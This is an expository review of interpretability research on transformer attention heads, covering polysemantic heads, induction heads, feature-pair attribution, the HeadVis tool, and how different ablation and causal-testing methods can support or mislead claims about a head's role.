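Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed every head in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ contains the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer, concatenated before the output matrix is applied. Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $z$ that the dictionary doesn't capture. Usually no more than about 20 features are active on a given token. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature might activate inside questions, for example, and another when the word "board" is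 likely to repeat.

Since $z$ has a separate block of entries for each head, so does every feature. Kissane and colleagues estimated how much head $k$ contributes to feature $i$ from the length of its block:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

For each head, they took the ten features with the highest share, and an annotator judged whether these were related.

| The head's ten features | Heads | Share |
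|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

They estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, counting every head outside the first row. They consider this a lower bound because a head with ten related features may have other roles further down the list.

But the estimate could also be too high. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic or context of a text, but the annotator counted it as polysemantic because the contexts were unrelated. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that one could equally call it a monosemantic "context" head. A single feature that doesn't fit a head's other features may also be a flaw in the dictionary rather than a second role. The survey is good evidence that most heads in this model have several roles, but the 90% figure depends on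 these judgments.

For head 10.2, they checked the result without the autoencoder. The head's features suggested that it did two unrelated tasks: repeating a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completing the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated every head in the layer in turn. Ablating 10.2 hurt performance most on both sets.

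Kadem and Zheng note that ablation alone cannot separate the functions of a polysemantic head. Prompts that require only one function, like those for head 10.2, partly solve this problem, but the researcher must first know what the functions are.

Newer models have such heads too. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads in EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 that served several relations between words, sometimes across different languages and grammatical phenomena.

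### Two induction heads and the word "and"

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, which seemed to duplicate each other. But the top features of head 5.1 activated when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, which suggested a difference. The head would predict "C" after "A B C … A B", but not after a match on "B" alone.

Kissane and colleagues tested this on random tokens. As the matching stretch grew from one token to two or more, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction predicts rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7. Head 5.5 was already at 0.7 with one matching token. They then took real passages with long matches and replaced a token so that only the last token of the match still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

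The usual test for induction heads, a long random sequence repeated once, would not show the difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5. Nearly every position in the second copy has a long match, so both heads should do well. In sentences about Mary and John, only a single name repeats, which may be why Wang and colleagues' circuit includes head 5.5 but not 5.1.

The features also helped explain how that circuit keeps track of "John". Wang and colleagues had found that the induction heads pass on a pointer to the name's earlier position, but they had not worked out what the pointer contained. Three features in layer 5 mattered most, and all three seemed to mark whether a repeated name had come before or after "and".

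To check this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from sentences that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, relative to setting the outputs to zero. Changing only "and" to "alongside" lowered the figure to 43%, and other substitutes also lowered it, to between 29% and 68%.

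The same analysis also complicates the label "S-inhibition head". In one path through the circuit, an S-inhibition head passes these features to name mover 9.9, where they affect its attention to the second of the two names. In "When Mary and John went to the store", they lower its attention to "John", as the label suggests, but in "When John and Mary went to the store", they raise its attention to "Mary".

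### An attention score as a sum of feature pairs

Kissane and colleagues worked out the last result by splitting an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this approach more broadly to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

The method uses the fact that, before the softmax, a head's score is linear in the residual-stream vector at each of the two positions. Suppose a sparse autoencoder writes the vector at the attending position as $x_q = \sum_i a_i u_i$ and the vector at the attended position as $x_k = \sum_j b_j v_j$, leaving aside constants and errors. Multiplying out the score gives one term for each pair of features:

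$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j$$

When a prompt first mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", the model completes it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate reasons for the attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue". The table illustrates them with invented numbers.

| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
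|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The score is the sum, 3.7. The first diagonal term is ordinary induction, and the second is a match between two names of relatives. A heat map would show one attention weight for both.

The head's output can be divided in a similar way. If a source feature with direction $v_s$ and activity $a_s$ influences a target feature in the next layer, with direction $v_t$ and activity $a_t$, then head $h$ carries

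$$\alpha_h\, a_s\, a_t\; v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s$$

of that influence, where $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. This identifies the heads that carry a particular piece of information, and the pairs of features then help explain why those heads attended where they did.

Kamath and colleagues used this to study multiple-choice questions. When the model answers "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads responsible for the answer attend to "1945". On that token, a "correct answer" feature interacts with a feature that indicates a multiple-choice answer is coming. The model's answer changed when they weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to another option.

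They also found heads that compare a claim with its subject. When the prompt asks whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another does so if they do not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the first vector of the score changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished $18 + 5 = 23$ from $18 + 6 = 23$, which suggests their role extends beyond colours.

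The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, because softmax computes each weight from the scores at all positions. A position with a score of 3 gets 95% of the weight if the only other position scores 0, but 5% if the other scores 6. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find which other positions were important in this way. They also labelled each head by its role on the prompt they were studying, and did not generally expect this to be its only role.

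### HeadVis

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined that expectation in *HeadVis*, starting from a broad sample of text. Their tool, also called HeadVis, shows the passages where a head attends most strongly and lets a researcher trace any attention weight back to pairs of features. They used it on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of which narrower studies had already labeled.

Anthropic released part of the code as *headvis*, a reference version it does not maintain. Lin and Chanin announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (June 2026) that the tool was available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

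### Rhymes and split years

The first of the four heads looked like an induction head, but on one poem it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction could not explain this, because "gleam" had not occurred before.

The pattern did not show what the two places had in common, but the feature pairs suggest that the head matched their sound, since a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the head copied the line break it attended to. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match translations, opposites, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The standard induction score would underrate all of these heads because it counts only repeated tokens.

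The evidence for the rhyme is an attribution on one example. The attribution shows which features contributed to the score, but Luger and colleagues do not report changing the sound to see whether the attention moved.

The second head came from work on line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the model decides where to end a line in text of fixed width. This "line width" head attends from one line break to an earlier one and helps calculate the length of the line. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it does two other things:

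- The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first.
- It also links the pieces of long words, as when it attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The attention patterns were enough to identify all three behaviours, which covered most of the examples. But tokens that look different to a reader might have similar vectors inside the head, in which case the three behaviours could be one. To check, Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed separate clusters in each. The researchers treat such clusters as a hint rather than proof, since the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones that affect the attention score.

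The researchers found the limits of the rule about years only when they tried every year in a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the model splits 1987 to 1999 in the same way. They do not explain the cutoff. Neither the patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed these limits, so a label that seems obvious from a handful of examples can still lead to wrong predictions.

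### An "answer selection" head that mostly sees no questions

The third head was one of those that Kamath and colleagues had found to choose answers to multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples from ordinary text contained such a question. The patterns gave only a vague idea of what it did, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

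Tracing the features on several examples suggested a common pattern. A feature at the attended position marks content as relevant, and a feature at the attending position indicates that the model is about to produce that kind of content. The head then copies the content. This happened in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, with different features each time. Luger and colleagues therefore redescribe the head as helping the model repeat earlier context by identifying what the model is about to mention.

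They looked for further support in the head's weights. Its key matrix maps the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, even though these features are almost at right angles in the residual stream. In the equivalent test on the line width head, however, the closest matches to a year feature were all other year features.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head is monosemantic, but they are not convinced. They studied only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test against the rest. The imprecision is a serious weakness because "repeats relevant context" would fit many heads that copy. So far, the evidence that the old label is incomplete is stronger than the evidence for the new one.

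### A head that attends to the item that does not belong

The fourth head attends mainly between places, people and sports teams. The examples did not fit the obvious explanation that it links related names. For instance, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for.

Luger and colleagues then tried the head on sentences they wrote themselves. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did. They also tested 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

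The head's weights suggest that it favors foreign cities indirectly, by lowering the scores of a country's own cities so that softmax shifts weight to the other tokens. On average, a country's query has a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, by contrast, a country and its own cities are positively related, at 0.17. If four domestic cities scored −2 and a foreign one scored 0, the foreign city would get about 65% of the five cities' combined weight. Luger and colleagues call the mechanism "same-set suppression".

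On ordinary text, the mechanism can be almost impossible to see from the tokens alone. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. A Zambia feature was active at "a" because an earlier head had moved it there from the name of a Zambian charity.

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. Both results support the idea that the head attends less when the two places match. But across the other 51 African countries the median weight was only 0.27, much closer to the result for Zambia than to 0.87, so being a different country evidently accounts for only part of the attention from "Ivory".

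Luger and colleagues say they understand this head only partially. Some of its strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others show attention between places in the same region. Their analysis also deals mainly with where the head attends, so it remains unclear what the head writes when it finds the odd one out, or how later layers use that output.

### Whether one head is the right unit

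If one head can have several roles, dividing it into smaller parts might describe it more accurately. Luger and colleagues suggest testing this on the line width head by finding the weights of three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and checking whether together they reproduce the original head's output. They had not run this test themselves.

Some roles may also be spread across several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. A head can be polysemantic without it, because the head can write its different roles in different directions, and later layers can tell them apart from that head's output alone. An MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them.

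Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition occurs in real language models but know of no confirmed case. Kissane and colleagues found suggestive evidence in a small two-layer model, where a feature for questions that begin with "Which" depended substantially on three heads. These heads moved information from "Which" to later words. This shows that several heads contributed to the feature, but not that each head's part can't be understood without the others.

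A third problem is that a single role may be too complex for a short description. The autoencoder features of Kissane and colleagues each write in one direction, whereas a head that copies can write in a different direction for every token. In the two-layer model, they found 586 features that came mainly from one induction head, and at least 450 of these each behaved like induction for one particular next token. The autoencoder thus split the head's single operation into hundreds of features. Luger and colleagues think such behaviours might be better understood as a whole.

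*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects to head labels more generally. It argues that cataloguing heads under separate names hides how they relate to one another and ignores polysemantic heads. The two induction heads in layer 5 are a good example, since their shared name hid a difference in how much text each one matches. But separate names can be a reasonable first step, and researchers found the difference between those two heads only because they asked why a model would need both.

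## How far causal tests support a head's label, 2025–2026

Researchers came to trust interventions more than attention weights because interventions let them change the model and measure the result. But ablation can also mislead, because it puts a model in a state it would never reach by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection to Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights, which no trained model had produced. Several recent studies examine how ablation can mislead.

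### What takes the place of the head's output

A head's output is its average over some dataset plus a part that varies from text to text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream for every input. Zero ablation of this head could do great damage, even though its output carries no information about the text.

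The main methods therefore answer different questions:

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | How much worse is the model with nothing at all from this head? |
| Mean | The head's average output over a dataset | How much does the model rely on what varies in the output across that dataset? |
| Resample | The head's output on another, randomly chosen text | How much worse is the model with a normal output that belongs to a different text? |
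| Pattern-preserving | Zeros, with all attention weights fixed at their normal values | How much does the head contribute apart from changing where later heads attend? |

Suppose a head outputs a single number, 9 on half of all texts and 11 on the other half, and damage is the squared difference between the replacement and the normal value. The average damage is then 101 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resample ablation. Only the difference between 9 and 11 carries information about the text, so nearly all of the damage from zero ablation comes from removing a constant. Resampling does more damage than using the mean because half of the time it supplies the value from the other half of the texts.

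McGrath and colleagues still consider resample ablation probably the most principled choice, since every replacement is an activation the model really produces. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, worry more about the false information it inserts, which they call spoofing. Their alternative replaces the output with whichever constant $a$ changes the predictions least:

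$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, \text{head} = a),\ M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered prediction is from it. A constant carries no information about the text, so any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from something other than losing that information. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component (a head or an MLP), optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation.

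The median component probably contributes little to this task, so side effects can make up most of its measured effect. For heads with large effects, the choice of ablation method seems to matter less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%. When Gould and colleagues replaced mean ablation with resampling, the share of their successor head's direct benefit that came from succession fell only from 38% to 33%.

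Pattern-preserving ablation, which Olsson and colleagues used on small models, keeps attention weights fixed. It therefore misses the main effect of previous-token and S-inhibition heads, which is to change where later heads attend. It also prevents later heads from compensating for the loss by attending elsewhere. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, got similar results with and without fixed attention weights when they studied how well models predict human reading times, but there is no reason to expect this in general.

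Researchers also have to choose which token positions to alter and whether to remove the suspected heads or everything except them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such choices and finds that no two of the earlier studies it compares made all six the same way.

### A coding error that mixes up the heads

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads has 64 entries in the vector that the output matrix multiplies. To remove one head, a program must set that head's entries to zero before the multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a program that set entries to zero after the multiplication, when every entry already contained contributions from all 12 heads.

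Suppose two invented heads have one entry each, 2 and 3. The output matrix turns the first into $2 \times (1, 1)$ and the second into $3 \times (1, -1)$, so the layer's output is $(5, -1)$. Correctly removing the first head leaves $(3, -3)$. Setting the first entry of the layer's output to zero instead gives $(0, -1)$, which keeps part of the first head's contribution and loses part of the second's.

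Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on a copying task. Each prompt was four random words followed by the first three again, and GPT-2 small had to predict the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The result was similar on DistilGPT2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.001.

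The error is easy to miss because the faulty version also changes the model's performance and produces a ranking of heads. Huang found it in one program, so it is unclear how many published results it affects.

### Five heads that matter, but perhaps not for copying

Even a correct ablation can seem to have no effect if the researcher measures only accuracy. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, although the typical probability of the correct word was only about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered that probability to about 0.29 on average, which may still be the highest of any word. On simple addition, the model got every answer wrong, so its accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which can fall in both cases.

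Huang picked the five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half, to avoid choosing heads that scored well on particular examples by chance. Removing them one at a time lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. Huang drew 1,000 sets of each kind, and none matched the selected five (p = 0.001, the lowest value this test can give).

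But the same heads also mattered for addition. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by only 0.139, so about two-thirds of the damage was common to both tasks. Random sets of heads had an excess at least this large in nearly 8% of draws (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the excess shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The selected heads did pass this test on DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001).

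Addition is an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small could not add in the first place, so a drop in the probability of the correct answer is hard to interpret as the loss of an ability. A comparison with another task the model can do would be more informative.

None of the five heads is among the induction heads that Wang and colleagues or Kissane and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small, even though the task closely resembles a standard example of induction. Four are in the first two layers, including head 0.10, which is a duplicate-token head in Wang and colleagues' circuit. When a single induction head is missing, others can probably take over, whereas damage in the first layers affects almost everything that follows. Huang used only zero ablation, which may also exaggerate the importance of early heads with a large constant output. Huang does not claim that the five heads perform induction.

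A whole circuit can also pass the standard causal test without being very specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five models for the heads and MLPs behind six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. Removing a task's circuit usually hurt performance more than removing random components, which is the standard comparison. But it lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' circuits did. With a different search method, the gap was 5.4 points.

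These circuits consisted largely of MLPs, so the result is weaker evidence about heads. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and only three of them were heads. One attended mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever words the task made relevant. The search method also affected the circuits more than the task did. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while those that one method found for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

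### Moving a head's output into another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four kinds of evidence that researchers tend to run together when they give a head a role:

- Necessity means that removing the head harms performance on the task.
- Decodability means that a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output.
- Repair means that restoring the head's normal output on the same prompt undoes the damage from ablation.
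- Transfer means that the head's output from a prompt about one operation, such as addition, makes the model perform that operation on a prompt that asks for another.

Quirke tested heads in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. The heads came from a search for those whose removal harmed performance on one kind of prompt more than on the others.

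Results on clock-time prompts in Qwen looked promising. Zero-ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Restoring head L0H0 while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% when the head was restored only while the model produced the answer.

Quirke then inserted this head's output from a prompt that adds hours to a time into one that subtracts them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, making it more than three times as likely. But the log-probability rose even more, by 1.338, in a control where the inserted output came from a prompt with the same operation as the target. Implausible answers also became more likely, so the head seems to have carried over much of the source prompt's context, not addition in particular.

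The table shows the individual heads in Quirke's main comparison, all of which Quirke counts as necessary and decodable. Repair is the share of the damage that Quirke undid by restoring the head's output over the prompt.

| Model and task | Head | Repair | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | Control moved as much |
| Llama, properties of numbers | L0H5 | 1.00 | No effect (+0.001) |
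| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | Wrong direction (−0.21) |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | Wrong direction (−0.02) |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | No effect (+0.001) |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 0.95 | Control moved as much |
| Qwen, arithmetic | L23H12 | 0.02 | Not applicable |

L23H12, the head labeled arithmetic, mattered only while the model produced its answer. On a larger set of prompts, removing the selected arithmetic heads harmed other tasks about as much as arithmetic. Calling L23H12 an arithmetic head would therefore be a mistake, even though it passed the original search.

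Decodability was a weak test for some of these heads. For Mistral's comparison prompts, a classifier identified the kind of prompt from the five selected heads with 91% accuracy. From L8H1 alone, it identified the particular comparison, such as "largest" or "smallest", only 4% of the time, below the roughly 20% expected from guessing among the five types. Moving this head's output did not transfer the comparison, which is unsurprising given that low accuracy.

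Quirke also checked whether similar methods could detect a transfer at all. Inserting a function vector into an ambiguous Qwen prompt raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but changed no answers when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation. Quirke then trained a small model on addition and subtraction three times. In one run, an inserted vector overrode the requested operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control.

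Both checks altered the residual stream rather than the output of a single head, so they do not show that the main experiment would have found a transferable operation in a head if one existed. Quirke does not treat the failures as proof that heads lack such operations. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 prompts per task, and the results for heads lack complete uncertainty estimates.

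Wang and colleagues achieved transfer with the S-inhibition heads, though a simple signal about which name to avoid may be easier to transfer than an operation such as addition. Many labels don't imply that a head holds an operation that can be transferred, so a label such as "direct-object head" could be correct even if the head failed Quirke's test.

### Gates that sort heads into three roles

Most ablations test a head while all the others work normally. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, and fit the gates to a task while leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. (In Voita and colleagues' pruning, the encoder itself continued to train.) The loss is

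$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

where $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the sigmoid function, rises with the gate and has a cap so that the task dominates. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1, and a negative one pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once with each, from the same starting point, and sort the heads by comparing the results:

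| Role | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

They repeated this ten times with different random seeds for each of three tasks in four Llama models. The next table gives the percentage of heads that got a label in all ten runs and the percentage that got one in at least one run, as ranges across the four models.

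| Task | Facilitating, all runs | Facilitating, at least one | Interfering, all runs | Interfering, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 | 0.0–0.2 | 51.3–59.2 |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 | 0.0–0.6 | 22.2–55.7 |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 | 0.1–1.3 | 13.8–47.2 |

In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads facilitated syntax in at least one run, and 57.2% interfered with it in at least one run. So at least 29% of heads received both labels for the same task.

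Using ten runs widens the gap between the share of heads that facilitate a task in every run and the share that do so at least once. About 26% of heads facilitated syntax in a typical run. If each run had chosen that many at random, about 95% would have facilitated it at least once and practically none every time. The sorting for syntax is thus more stable than chance, but not by much. For mathematics, about 53% of heads facilitated the task in a typical run. By chance, only 0.2% of heads would have done so in all ten runs, far below the actual 18–38%.

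Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. It is therefore risky to call a head necessary for a task based on one fit.

The gate results are weaker evidence against the idea that a head has a single function. If two heads both copy names and the model needs only one, the fit may keep either head and close the other's gate. The discarded head would be labelled "irrelevant" in that run even though it still copies names. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the gates show which heads matter for a task but not what those heads compute.

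A variant of the method gives somewhat more direct evidence of what heads do. Nam and colleagues fitted gates that made a Llama model fail at tasks demonstrated by examples but still succeed when the prompt described the task in words. On a sixth task left out of the fitting, accuracy with examples fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions often stayed close to normal. But when the left-out task was turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. The two abilities therefore seem to depend on different but overlapping sets of heads.

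### The evidence for one hypothetical head

Suppose a researcher suspects that one head supplies the city when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". She runs five tests, with these invented results:

| Test | Result | What she can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | From "in", the head gives "Colosseum" a weight of 0.70 | At "in", the head puts most of its weight on the landmark's position |
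| Norm-weighted attention | The contribution from "Colosseum" has a length of 1.4, and all the others together come to 0.2 | Most of what the head writes there comes from that position |
| Direction of the output | The head directly adds 1.5 to the logit of "Rome" and 0.1 to that of "Paris" | The head's output favours the right city over this alternative |
| Mean ablation on new prompts | Rome's lead over Paris falls by 0.9, compared with 0.1 for similar heads, and other tasks hardly suffer | On these prompts, the model relies on what varies in this head's output, more than on similar heads and more than on the other tasks tested |
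| Transfer | The head's output from "The Louvre is in" changes the answer to "Paris" in 60% of cases, while its output from a prompt about another landmark in Rome changes the answer in 2% | The output carries information that helps determine the city, and this information still works in another prompt |

The head directly gives "Rome" a lead of 1.4 over "Paris", but removing the head reduces that lead by only 0.9. Self-repair by later heads could explain the difference, so 0.9 may not be the head's full contribution.

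The transfer result depends heavily on its control. If output from a prompt about another landmark in Rome had also changed the answer in 60% of cases, she could conclude only that output from a different prompt disrupts the model. If the transfer had failed but the other results stood, she could still say that the head promotes "Rome" and that the model relies on the head for these prompts.

Even with all five results, she has tested the head only on short sentences about landmarks. To call it a "location head", she would also need to find out what it does on ordinary text.
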